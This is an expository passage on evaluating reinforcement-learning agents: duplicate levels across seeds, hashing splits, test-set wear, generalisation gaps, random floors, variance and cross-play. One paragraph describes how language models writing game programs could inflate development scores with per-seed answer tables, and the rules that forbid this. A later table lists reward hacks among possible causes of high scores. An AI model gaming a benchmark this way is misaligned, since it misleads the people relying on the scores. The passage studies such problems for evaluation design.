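Separate training and test seeds can still produce the same levels. Chen and colleagues found this when they audited their own experiments on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their agents saw pictures of six-by-six boards with one box. The 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 distinct boards. The benchmark used 128 other seeds, which produced 124 distinct boards, and 104 of those were also among the training boards. The 256 seeds reserved for validation produced 249 boards, and 205 of those also occurred in the rest of the training pool. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on such puzzles can favour the one that has memorised the most.

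Drawing seeds from a larger range doesn't help if the game has few levels. If a game has N equally likely levels and training uses n random seeds, the chance that a new seed gives a level from the training set is about 1 − e^(−n/N). In the invented bargaining game, suppose both valuations are whole numbers from 1 to 100. There are then 10,000 levels, and 10,000 training seeds will cover about 63 percent of them. The memoriser would have a stored offer for most of the held-out seeds and might pass the test.

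Chen and colleagues built a new holdout set of 1,024 puzzles, none of which exactly matched a board from training, validation or the benchmark. They then ran the same trained agents on it. In some of the methods below, "replay" means that the agent trains again on its own past successes, and "curriculum" means that it practises most on puzzles it solves about half the time. All scores are percentages of puzzles solved:

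| Training method | Benchmark | Holdout without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training (three runs) | 84.8 | 74.6 |
| Longer training | 89.8 | 83.4 |
| Longer training with replay | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| Longer training with curriculum | 90.6 | 85.3 |
| Longer training with both | 92.7 | 84.4 |
| Curriculum from the start | 89.1 | 81.0 |

Every method lost between 5 and 10 points on the holdout. Memorisation may not explain the whole loss, because the holdout may also be harder. Chen and colleagues built it from 5,881 candidate puzzles, after rejecting 4,828 of them because they matched a training board. Boards that many seeds produce were the most likely to be rejected, so the remaining puzzles are ones that the generator rarely makes. Chen and colleagues say that the drop doesn't isolate memorisation.

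The 104 shared boards are also an upper limit on how many an agent had practised, because the audit compares the benchmark with every board that the agents could have trained on. In basic training an agent played 200 rounds of 32 puzzles, so it met at most 6,400 of the 65,535 seeds and had probably practised few of the shared boards. Chen and colleagues also found duplicates in FrozenLake, where 226 of the 512 evaluation maps also occurred in training. Scores hardly changed on maps without duplicates, going from 18.5 to 17.7 percent for one kind of agent and from 14.6 to 15.1 percent for the other. Both kinds had trained only briefly and usually failed, so they may not have had time to memorise much.

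A researcher can test directly whether the two sets differ in difficulty, most easily by running a random policy on both. Reveron-Fonseca reports success rates of 15.6 percent on the validation maps and 14.1 percent on the test maps, which suggests that the two sets are similarly difficult. In Sokoban, a random player may hardly ever succeed, so comparing the lengths of the shortest solutions would be more informative.

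### Comparing levels instead of seeds

The basic remedy is to hash each generated level and discard any level whose hash has already appeared. A hash is a short fingerprint that is the same for identical data and almost certainly different otherwise. Reveron-Fonseca hashed the grid, the agent's position and direction, and anything the agent was carrying, and removed repeats within and between the sets of maps. The hash must exclude the seed, or levels from different seeds will never match. Whether to include graphics is a matter of judgement. In Procgen, a hash of the screen would treat the same layout with different artwork as two levels.

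Exact matching also misses rotated and mirrored copies of training levels. In Chen and colleagues' holdout, 728 of the 1,024 puzzles were such copies. The number rose to 914 when they also ignored where the player started within the area it could reach without pushing the box. Whether these copies matter depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Solving a rotated copy is some evidence of skill, because the network can't simply replay stored moves, but it is weak evidence that the agent can solve a new kind of puzzle. To catch the copies, the researcher can hash all eight orientations of a board, including mirrored ones, and use the smallest hash as the board's identity. This doesn't make sense for a game like CoinRun, where gravity makes an upside-down level a different problem.

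If very few test levels pass the check for copies, the game is too small to test for memorisation. Only 6 of the 128 benchmark puzzles had no rotated, mirrored or exact copy in the training pool. A larger board would supply more puzzles but also change the task. Chen and colleagues' text-reading agents solved 75 to 80 percent of puzzles on the small boards, but between 20 and 30 percent on eight-by-eight boards with two boxes.

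Researchers can avoid the bias towards rare boards by letting each level's hash decide its group, instead of choosing the training seeds first and then filtering the test set against them. For example, if the hash, read as a number, ends in 00 to 09, the level goes to the test group, and no seed that produces it may appear in training. A common board is then as likely to end up in the test group as a rare one. This works less well if a handful of boards make up most of the game, because the result then depends heavily on which group those few land in. Near-copies can also be split between the two groups. A bargain with valuations of 80 and 50 has a different hash from one with 80 and 51, but the same offer will probably work in both.

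### Other leaks

An agent that can read the seed, which might appear in a debugging field in the observation or in a file name, can look up the level. This is a more practical concern now that language models write game-playing programs. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models improve such programs over up to 30 attempts, using development seeds that start at 0, and then tested the best program on seeds that start at 10,000. A model could raise its development score by writing a table of the right moves for each seed, so their rules forbid such tables, along with file and network access. The test seeds would have exposed a table anyway, but because only the program with the best development score was tested, the table would already have displaced more general programs.

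Predictable random numbers cause a similar problem. In PEGASUS, the policy's input includes the state of the game but not the list of random numbers. If the list were included, the search would favour policies that use it to predict future random events. A badly designed generator may give an agent the same advantage by letting it work out the next number from earlier ones. Some simple generators also give similar first numbers for neighbouring seeds, so seeds 0 to 199 and 200 to 299 may produce more similar levels than the researcher expects.

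Evaluation can also affect training if the two share a random-number generator. In some of Chen and colleagues' runs, the program picked a random move when it couldn't read a language model's answer. It used the training generator to do this even during evaluation, so testing the agent could change its later training. Chen and colleagues have since switched to separate generators, which prevent this.

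The same list of seeds may not always produce the same test set. Chen and colleagues' generator for the larger Sokoban boards sometimes had to retry, and the retry depended on a value that changes each time Python starts, so about 7 percent of those boards could differ between runs of the program. Saving the levels, or at least their hashes, would reveal such a change.

Researchers also need a rule for seeds that crash the game, or they could drop inconvenient ones. Zheng and colleagues replace the first failed seed with 100,000, the second with 100,001 and so on, so they can't choose the replacements. But each policy gets replacements only for its own failures, so two policies may end up playing different levels. Zheng and colleagues attribute the crashes, which are typical of the game Pong, to the environment rather than the policy. If a policy's way of playing sends the game into an endless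 loop, though, replacing the seed removes a result that the policy caused. It would be fairer to replace a failed seed for every policy in the comparison and report how often this happened.

### How a test set wears out

The most common leak is through the developer. Someone who looks at the test score, changes the agent and looks again is using the test set for validation. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes in turn and keeps each one only if the test score goes up. Each trial gives a yes or no, so the process could end in any of 2^100 policies. With 200 test levels, the formula for fixed levels gives a guaranteed maximum error of 0.43, up from 0.10 for a single look and the same as for training on those levels. This is the worst case and the effect is usually smaller, but a language model that edits and tests programs automatically can run 100 trials very quickly. In one of the four example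 learning runs that Zheng and colleagues show, a program improved substantially on the development seeds but then did poorly on the test seeds.

The Sokoban results are another small example. Among the four methods with longer training, replay combined with curriculum had the highest benchmark score, 92.7, so anyone choosing by the benchmark would have picked it. Curriculum alone scored highest on both the validation puzzles (92.6 against 92.2) and the holdout (85.3 against 84.4). The differences are about a point and each method had only one run, so this could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues used the validation puzzles to choose. In other experiments, they had plotted the test score every 10 to 25 rounds of training. They acknowledge that this made peeking possible, so they report the final checkpoint rather than the one with the best test score.

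Developers can overfit even when every agent gets new levels. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) describes an extreme case in which someone submits an algorithm that already contains the best policy for a well-known benchmark, so it beats every algorithm that has to learn, without learning anything itself. More often, designers unintentionally build in their knowledge of the test through many small choices about settings that happen to suit it.

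Whiteson and colleagues propose testing on environments drawn at random from a wider family, such as a simulated helicopter in unknown winds. The test can be open or secret. In the open version, designers know the family and can practise on as many examples as they like, except those in the test. Ordinary held-out seeds work like this. In the secret version, designers get a fixed set of examples and never learn how the evaluator generates the rest. This also protects against an agent that suits a known generator but fails in the real conditions it was meant to imitate.

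Keeping test seeds secret requires a trusted third party, and the secrecy doesn't last. Whiteson and colleagues think it is practical for competitions, where everyone's agent faces the test at about the same time, but probably not for comparisons over several years. The Obstacle Tower Challenge, a 2019 contest in a randomly generated 3D tower, used five evaluation seeds, numbered 1001 to 1005. Anyone might have guessed those numbers, so the secrecy depended on a lock that stopped the released game from running them. The organisers revealed the seeds afterwards, so the five towers could no longer serve as a secret test for later agents.

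Whiteson and colleagues also thought that overfitting to particular data was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can always generate more data. The CoinRun and Procgen results show that this is true only when researchers use the simulator to do so.

### Limiting the training levels in a competition

A competition that measures generalisation has to control what agents train on as well as what they are tested on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation*, the Procgen paper, only recommends a number of training levels, and a contestant who used more would have an advantage. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers' account of the 2020 Procgen competition, describes the competition as the first, to their knowledge, to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated games.

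Contestants submitted the code that trains an agent, and the organisers ran it. In the warm-up and the first round, the code could use every level, because those rounds didn't measure generalisation. In the second round, the organisers' system set the number of levels to 200 whenever the code created a game, so the organisers didn't have to rely on contestants to report how many levels an agent had seen.

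One contestant wanted to choose which levels the agent practised on at each stage, which in Procgen means closing the game and creating it again with a different starting seed. Another pointed out that this could be used to get round the limit. Two games that start at seeds 0 and 200 each have 200 levels, but an agent that trains on both has seen 400. The limit has to apply to the whole training run, so the organisers need to either also fix the starting seed or count the distinct levels the agent meets.

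### A split in code

The following pseudocode combines these precautions for a single study. The secret key is a long random number that the agent and the training code never receive.

```
function identity(level):
    # use only the symmetries that leave this game unchanged
    return smallest hash among the symmetric copies of level

function group(level):
    x = keyed_hash(secret_key, identity(level)) mod 100
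    if x < 10: return "test"
    if x < 20: return "validation"
    return "training"

# 1. Build the three sets before any training
seen = empty set
for seed in list_of_random_seeds:
    level = generate(seed)
    g = group(level)
    if identity(level) not in seen and sets[g] is not full:
        add identity(level) to seen
        save level in sets[g]
if any set is not full:
    stop("too few distinct levels in this game")
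lock sets["test"]

# 2. Train and choose
repeat until the budget runs out:
    level = random choice from sets["training"], using training_rng
    play and learn            # the agent never sees the seed
    at regular intervals:
        save a checkpoint
        score it on sets["validation"], using evaluation_rng
chosen = checkpoint with the best validation score

# 3. Open the test set once
function final_test(all_chosen_agents, analysis_file):
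    if opening_log exists:
        stop("the test set has already been used")
    write hash(analysis_file) and hash(all_chosen_agents) to opening_log
    unlock sets["test"]
    return scores of all_chosen_agents on sets["test"]
```

The program saves levels instead of seeds, so a later change in the generator can't alter the test. It puts all copies of a level in the same group and stops if the game runs out of new levels. The final function takes every agent in the comparison at once, because testing them one at a time would let the developer adjust the second agent after seeing the first one's results.

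Skipping repeats gives each distinct level equal weight. To estimate the average score in ordinary play, where some levels come up more often, a researcher should record how many seeds produced each test level and weight its score by that number. A researcher working alone can also get around the lock by deleting the opening log and starting again, so the code guards only against accidents and passing temptation. If a prize or a reputation is at stake, someone else should hold the test set.

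## Measuring the gap between training and held-out seeds

Once the levels are in separate groups, the researcher can score the agent on both and subtract. If J_train(π) is the average score of a policy π on its training levels and J_held-out(π) is its average on held-out ones, the generalisation gap is

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_held-out(π).

A large gap suggests memorisation, but a small gap may not show that the agent generalises. An agent that has learned nothing does equally badly on both sets of seeds, so its gap is about zero. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues make this point about random policies in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They recommend judging agents mainly by the held-out score and using the gap as a supplement.

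Suppose agent A solves 95 percent of its training levels and 80 percent of new ones, while agent B solves 60 and 58 percent. B has a much smaller gap, but A is better at new levels. Kirk and colleagues see a case for preferring an agent like B, because benchmark games often differ a lot from the real task and B's score changes less when the levels change. With these numbers the case is weak, because A would have to lose another 22 points before B caught up.

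The gap also depends on which levels count as training levels. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) tested methods that generate new practice levels for the agent. The resulting agents tended to do well on levels like those they had practised on, but did badly on both the original training set and the test set. The gap between their scores on those two sets was therefore small, even though they had learned to play the wrong kind of level.

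### The random floor

A researcher can recognise an agent that has learned nothing by comparing its score with the random floor, measured on the same levels with the same evaluation program. Keshari did this for eight Procgen games in September 2026, and measuring the floor took only minutes. The agents trained on 200 levels per game for 8 million steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Two network designs and three training seeds gave six networks per game. Each network played 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on levels from a held-out set of 100.

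These are the average scores on held-out levels, along with the gap when the agents sampled their actions:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable actions | Gap (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
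| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and heist have almost the same gap, but the agents generalised better in miner. On held-out levels, they scored five times the floor in miner and did no better than random play in heist. Heist gives 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, so these scores mean that the agents finished about 29 percent of the held-out levels and the random policy about 32 percent.

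In heist, longer training widened the gap without helping on new levels. After 25 million steps, the training score was 6.94, up from 4.42 and far above the training floor of 3.54. The held-out score was 3.00, still about the same as its floor. The longer runs also played 256 copies of the game at once instead of 16, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference.

In heist, even the random policy scored higher on training levels (3.54) than on held-out ones (3.15). The difference is within the noise, but the held-out levels may have been slightly harder to finish by luck. A researcher can allow for this by subtracting the random policy's score on each set of levels, the floor, before computing the gap. At 8 million steps, this reduces heist's gap from 1.54 to (4.42 − 3.54) − (2.88 − 3.15) = 1.15. The correction requires measuring the floor on both sets, as Keshari recommends.

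With sampled actions, the agents clearly beat random play on held-out levels in five of the eight games, and the results for bigfish and bossfight were inconclusive. Keshari warns that beating random play shows only that an agent is better than chance. Cobbe and colleagues had used a stricter zero point for Procgen, based on an agent trained without seeing the screen. In the easy version of CoinRun, this blind agent scores about 5 out of 10, compared with 3.28 for random play and 5.72 for Keshari's agents. An agent could therefore get about 70 percent of the advantage that Keshari's agents have over chance without seeing the screen.

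### Sampled or most probable actions

The same network can pass or fail depending on how the evaluation program picks its actions. In miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 when they sampled their actions. When the same networks always took their most probable action, they scored 0.60, and all six were below the floor. In fruitbot, always taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling, again in all six runs, so no standard correction can convert scores from one rule to the other.

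A likely explanation for miner is that the agents got stuck. Suppose an agent in a dead end gives "left" a probability of 30 percent and "right" 28 percent. If it always takes the most probable action and there is a wall to its left, nothing on the screen changes and it will choose left forever. If it sampled from the probabilities instead, it would soon choose another action and get out.

Another possible explanation is that Procgen's controls split the probability of one move across several equivalent actions. The games share 15 actions, but many have identical effects, and in miner only five are distinct. If a policy gives each of three "left" buttons 20 percent and "up" 25 percent, the total probability of moving left is 60 percent, but the most probable single action is "up". Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The choice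 changed on 38 percent of steps in miner and 73 percent in heist, but the scores stayed below the floor, at 0.47 and 0.08. This favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test missed actions that are equivalent only in some situations.

Sampling isn't always better in principle either. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an ideal maze-solving agent might act decisively in mazes like those it knows and explore at random in others. Common training methods that encourage randomness don't account for how unsure the agent should be, so they can make it act too randomly or not randomly enough.

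Researchers should report whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one, and should use the same rule on the training and held-out levels. In the game miner, sampling on the training levels and taking the most probable action on the held-out ones would give a gap of 6.88 instead of 1.55. If the finished system will always take its most probable action, researchers should test it that way.

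Keshari looked for such problems in the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions when they test policies of this kind. Nine of them sample because of a default setting or reused training code, not because of an explicit choice in the evaluation code. None choose actions differently on training and held-out levels, so the audit doesn't show that any published gap is wrong. But six projects report a running average over test episodes played while the agent was still learning. This average mixes several versions of the network, so it isn't the score of any single agent that someone could save and use.

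Some researchers judge whether training has worked by entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities, but it is a poor substitute for the floor. With cut-offs that Keshari chose for this purpose, high entropy would have raised doubts about six of the eight games, including miner and fruitbot, where the agents did far better than chance. Between 32 and 66 percent of the entropy came from probability being split between buttons that do the same thing.

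### Four sources of noise

All these scores would have been somewhat different with other training seeds, other levels or just another attempt. Reveron-Fonseca separated these effects in October 2026, using 60 of the agents that search for a ball on a small grid. Half had memory and half did not. Each finished network played the same 64 test maps three more times, with only the random choice of actions changing. The results vary for four reasons:

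- Some training seeds produce better networks than others.
- Some maps are harder for every network.
- A particular network may do unusually well or badly on a particular map.
- The same network can succeed on a map in one attempt and fail in the next.

With n_s training seeds, n_m maps and n_r attempts per map, the variance of the average score is

σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_map / n_m + σ²_seed×map / (n_s n_m) + σ²_attempt / (n_s n_m n_r).

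For the agents without memory, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the four variances were:

| Source | Variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | More training runs |
| Map | 0.0911 | More maps |
| Seed and map together | 0.0184 | More of either |
| Attempt | 0.1313 | More of either, or more attempts |

With these values, the formula gives a standard error of 8.3 percentage points for estimating how well a design does on new maps from one network making one attempt at each of 64 maps. Training 30 networks reduces the error to 4.0 points, but training more hardly helps, because the map term alone contributes 3.8. Testing the same 30 networks on 200 maps would reduce the error to 2.4 points without further training.

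The map term matters less when a researcher compares two designs on the same maps and makes no claim about other maps, because a hard map is hard for both designs. Reveron-Fonseca also trained both designs from the same 30 training seeds and compared them seed by seed. On this basis, 11 pairs of runs would be enough to detect a true 10-point difference between the designs on held-out maps (not a 10-point generalisation gap) 80 percent of the time. Detecting a 20-point difference would take 3 pairs, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 43. Making three attempts per map instead of one would only reduce the 43 pairs to 36, because most of the variation comes from the training seeds.

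Researchers often replace the score with a verdict on whether the agent has "acquired" the task. In Reveron-Fonseca's version, the agent had to reach at least 75 percent success on 32 validation maps at two consecutive checkpoints. About 76 percent of the variation in this verdict between runs was evaluation noise. The verdict changed for 8 of the 30 saved networks with memory when they played again. A cut-off makes the verdict noisy because runs at 74 and 76 percent get opposite verdicts, and chance alone moves a score on 32 maps by several points. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often two designs acquire the task would take 93 pairs of runs.

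No single number of training seeds suits every experiment. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments. On average, the 95 percent confidence interval was about plus or minus 90 percent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. *CRAX* describes the benefit of using more than five as small on most tasks. But an interval of plus or minus 22 percent can't separate two methods that differ by 10 percent, and on three of the tasks the interval was still around plus or minus 30 percent with ten seeds.

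### How many held-out levels to use

Reveron-Fonseca's agents with memory succeeded on 84 percent of the 64 test maps on average. For one network with that score, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.84 × 0.16 / 64) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. This is the usual formula for yes-or-no results, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests too. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from 75 to 93 percent.

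That interval is slightly too narrow for so few levels. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals of this kind from 100 questions contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time instead of 95. The formula fails completely for an agent that solves all 64 levels, because it gives an error of zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can compute. The Wilson interval is 73 to 91 percent for the agent above, and 94 to 100 percent for one with a perfect score.

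A generalisation gap has more error than either of its scores, because the errors of both contribute. With n levels in each set and success near 80 percent on both, the 95 percent interval extends

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

either way. With 64 levels in each set, that is 14 points, which would hide all but the worst memorisation. Getting it down to 5 points takes about 490 levels in each set. Detecting a true gap of 5 points 80 percent of the time takes about 1,000.

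Many experiments have fewer than 490 training levels. With 200, the interval extends at least 5.5 points on either side of the measured gap, however many held-out levels are used, because the 200 may be easier or harder than average. Training more networks on the same 200 levels doesn't remove this uncertainty. In the CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues generated a new training set for each training seed, so their averages also even out differences in difficulty between training sets.

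Comparing two agents' held-out scores is easier than measuring either agent's generalisation gap, because both agents can play the same levels. The researcher can then analyse the difference on each level, which removes much of the effect of difficulty. A generalisation gap can't benefit in the same way, because its training and held-out levels have to be different. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much a paired comparison can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical language models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the researcher ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

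These calculations depend on several assumptions about independence:

- The levels are independent random draws from the same generator. Copies and near-copies of a level provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, which is another reason to hash levels and remove repeats.
- Each level contributes one result. If the agent tries a level several times, the researcher averages those attempts first.
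- Nobody used the held-out levels to choose the agent.
- The interval describes one finished network. A claim about the training method needs several training runs as well.

Counting repeated attempts on the same map as independent results can make a result look far more precise than it is. Suppose one of the agents without memory tries each of 64 maps ten times. Treating these as 640 independent results gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The correct standard error for performance on new maps, calculated from Reveron-Fonseca's variances, is about 4.4, because there are still only 64 maps. The same mistake occurs in language model testing when several questions about one passage are treated as independent. Miller found that correcting for this roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34.

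### Which ability produced the score

Even a precise held-out score doesn't show how an agent does well on new levels. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, agents with memory beat those without it by 25 points on test maps that neither had trained on, but tests on the sealed maps had already shown that most of that advantage came from counting steps.

Further experiments supported this explanation. Reveron-Fonseca's agents trained with their memory erased at every step succeeded on 67.0 percent of the sealed maps, compared with 95.0 percent for agents with working memory. Giving the memoryless agents the time step, with no other change, raised their success rate to 91.5 percent. A network a quarter of the size reached 90.7 percent with the time step, so network size explained little of the difference. Of the 34 percentage points between the smallest network and the one with memory, the time step accounted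 for 78 percent and extra size for 9 percent.

The time step matters in this game because an episode ends after 32 steps and the reward for finding the ball shrinks at every step. The same view of the grid is therefore worth more early in an episode than late. An agent that has no information about the time step has to learn one average value for both, which probably makes its training less effective. Reveron-Fonseca could read the time step fairly accurately from the internal state of the agents with memory, so those agents evidently tracked it.

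All of this is compatible with real generalisation, because counting steps works on any map. But it would be a mistake to expect the agents to do well at a task that requires remembering where things are. Telling such explanations apart requires further comparisons that each change one thing the agent can see or do. The result comes from one task with small networks, and the time step may matter much less in games without a time limit.

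### Reading the two scores together

A held-out score can also be low because the held-out levels are harder. One way to check is to train a separate agent on the test set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a model scored 74.0 percent on the test questions whether reinforcement learning had used the training questions or the test questions. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it scored 42.0 percent after training on the training questions and 64.2 percent after training on the test questions.

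They conclude that such benchmarks can no longer show whether reinforcement learning generalises. A reading more favourable to the benchmarks is that there may have been little memorisation to detect. The model that practised on the test questions still got a quarter of them wrong, so it can't have memorised them all.

With game levels, the researcher can also separate memorisation from a difference in difficulty by swapping the training and held-out sets. Suppose an agent trained on set A scores 20 points lower on set B, and an agent trained on B scores 10 points lower on A. If memorisation widens both gaps by the same amount, and its effect simply adds to that of any difference in difficulty, then it accounts for 15 points, the average of the two gaps, and B is 5 points harder than A. The sets should be the same size, and the researcher should swap them only after the final test, because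 the held-out levels are no longer held out once an agent has trained on them.

The table below gives likely causes for each combination of scores, where "high" means well above the random floor and "low" means near or below it. In the invented bargaining game, the memoriser belongs in the second row and the other three buyers in the first.

| Training | Held-out | Likely causes | Useful checks |
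|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A rule that works on new levels; a game that one list of moves can win; held-out levels that copy training levels; a reward hack or an opponent's weakness that is present on every level | Train a blind agent; look for copies; change the opponents; measure the real goal separately from the reward |
| High | Low | Memorisation; held-out levels that are simply harder; a different action rule or game setting in the two tests | Add training levels; compare the random floors; swap the sets; check the evaluation code |
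| Low | Low | Too little training; a game too hard for the method; an action rule that makes the agent get stuck | Train for longer; try easier levels; compare sampled and most probable actions |
| Low | High | Easier held-out levels; too few levels to rule out chance; a training score that includes early, weaker versions of the network; mislabelled sets | Score one saved network on both sets; compare the random floors; test on more levels |

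## Testing whether an agent has overfitted to its opponents

A new environment seed may change an opponent's random choices, but not the rule it uses to make them. Held-out seeds therefore can't expose an agent that depends on one opponent's habits, like the clock-watcher in the invented bargaining game, and the researcher has to change the opponent instead.

Agents that learn together can also overfit to their teammates, settling into routines that depend on those particular partners. Tessera and colleagues trained four agents together and found that their scores roughly halved when scripted players replaced two of them.

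### Pairing agents from separate runs

The cheapest source of unfamiliar opponents is the experiment itself. Researchers usually repeat training with several training seeds anyway, and the agents from one run have never met those from another. Cross-play pairs them up:

1. Train the same set-up several times, changing only the training seed.
2. Pair player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run, and record each pair's average score in a table.
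3. Average the diagonal of the table, where the two players trained together. Call this D.
4. Average all the other cells, where the players are strangers. Call this O.
5. Calculate the proportional loss, (D − O)/D.

Suppose a researcher trains a buyer and a seller together in three separate runs of the bargaining game. A pair's score is the total profit that the two make per episode, so they do best by trading whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. In one run, the seller may learn to open at exactly twice its limit and the buyer to halve the opening price. In another, the seller may open 30 above its limit. A buyer from the first run will misjudge the second seller and lose deals. The scores might look like this:

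| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| Buyer 2 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Buyer 3 | 12 | 6 | 16 |

Here D is (15 + 14 + 16)/3 = 15 and O is (8 + 11 + 10 + 7 + 12 + 6)/6 = 9, so the proportional loss is (15 − 9)/15, or 40 percent. In the separate columns, seller 1 averages 11 with unfamiliar buyers and seller 2 only 7, so seller 2 relies more on habits that work only with the buyer it trained with. The nine cells come from only three training runs, and one odd seller affects a whole column, so any confidence interval should treat the runs as the sample.

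Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this measure under the name joint-policy correlation. They used games in which two agents move around a grid and see only the squares near them. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In gathering, the agents collect apples, and in pathfind both earn a point when both reach their destinations. Each score is the two players' combined total, averaged over 100 episodes:

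| Game and map | Trained together (D) | Trained apart (O) | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The printed averages for small3 give a loss of 60.7 percent, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The runs differed only in their training seed, yet on the largest laser-tag map the agents lost most of their score when paired with agents from other runs. The loss grew with the size of the map, as each agent saw a smaller part of it. Gathering and pathfind showed almost no loss, presumably because those games require little coordination. On small4, training each agent against a mixture of other policies cut the loss to 15.0 percent. Scores between agents trained together fell slightly,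 from 20.15 to 18.72, while scores between agents from different runs rose from 5.71 to 15.90.

The formula needs scores that are clearly above zero. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a related measure for each pair of runs. If J(i, j) is the score when player 1 from run i meets player 2 from run j, then the similarity of the two runs is

s(i, j) = (J(i, j) + J(j, i)) / (J(i, i) + J(j, j)).

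In the bargaining example, this is 0.74 for runs 1 and 3 but only 0.43 for runs 2 and 3. Agents occasionally score higher with unfamiliar players than with familiar ones, in which case the paper caps the value at 1. It also assigns a 1 when all the scores are zero, because it treats both runs as having failed in the same way. That rule suits the paper's purpose, which is to sort agents into groups. In a test for overfitting, it would give a perfect result to agents that had learned nothing, so a researcher should also check that D is well above the level reached by random play.

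Cross-play averages have a more serious weakness in games where one side's win is the other's loss. If the game and the training treat both sides alike, agents that trained together win about half their games against each other. Agents from different runs also win about half on average, because each is equally unfamiliar with the other. The difference between D and O is then about zero however badly the agents have overfitted. Individual rows can still show which runs are stronger, but testing whether all of them have overfitted requires an opponent from outside those runs.

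### A collapse that self-play did not show

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a case of this kind. Two agents move around a ten-by-ten grid and paint the squares they stand on. An agent can also lock its current square, which stops the other from repainting it. The agent that holds more squares after 250 steps wins. The agents have separate networks and learn at the same time by playing each other.

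The first version had five programming faults, including a bonus for locked squares that grew until it outweighed every other reward. After 84,000 episodes, the agent won 26.8 percent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. With the faults fixed, a new agent won 73.5 percent after 8,000 episodes. Singh kept training it, and by episode 12,000 its win rate against the random player had fallen to 21.6 percent, far below the 50 percent that a random player would have won. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 percent throughout.

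Singh attributes this to each agent specialising more and more in countering the other's current habits. Both changed at about the same pace, so neither pulled ahead and the training record showed no sign of the problem. A score so far below the random floor could have other causes. Keshari's agents fell below it in some Procgen games when they always took their most probable action, so it would be sensible to test the agent both that way and with sampled actions before attributing the score to the opponent.

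Singh then replaced the usual opponent with a random player in 20 percent of training episodes. Across ten training seeds, the agents won an average of 77.1 percent of their games against the random player, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points and a range from 55.7 to 93.9 percent. Self-play win rates still predicted these scores poorly. One agent won 49.9 percent of its self-play games and 84.8 percent against the random player, while another won 56.1 percent in self-play and 55.7 percent against the random player. The correlation between the two rates was 0.47, which could easily be chance with only ten runs.

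The recovery doesn't show that these agents can beat a held-out opponent. In the first experiment, the agent had never trained against the random player, so the fall to 21.6 percent is good evidence that it had come to do badly against an unfamiliar opponent. In the second, the agents played the random player in a fifth of their training episodes, so the 77.1 percent measures success against an opponent they had practised on. They might still lose to an unfamiliar one, such as a simple scripted player that heads for the nearest unpainted square.

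The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the collapse comes from one training run and the recovery from ten. Singh's significance test treats the 21.6 percent from the single run as exact, although another run without random opponents might have ended much higher or lower.

Practice against the random player was not always enough. In another run, Singh kept the random opponents but stopped scaling the network's inputs to a common range. At one point that agent won 97 to 100 percent of its recent self-play games, but by the end it won only 12.6 percent against the random player. Singh attributes this to the same specialisation, but the agent had met the random player in a fifth of its episodes, so the poorly scaled inputs may have caused other problems too.

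A better test would have each of the ten agents play the opponents from the other nine runs, as well as a few scripted players that none of the agents had faced. This would need no more training.

### Overfitting to a simulated user

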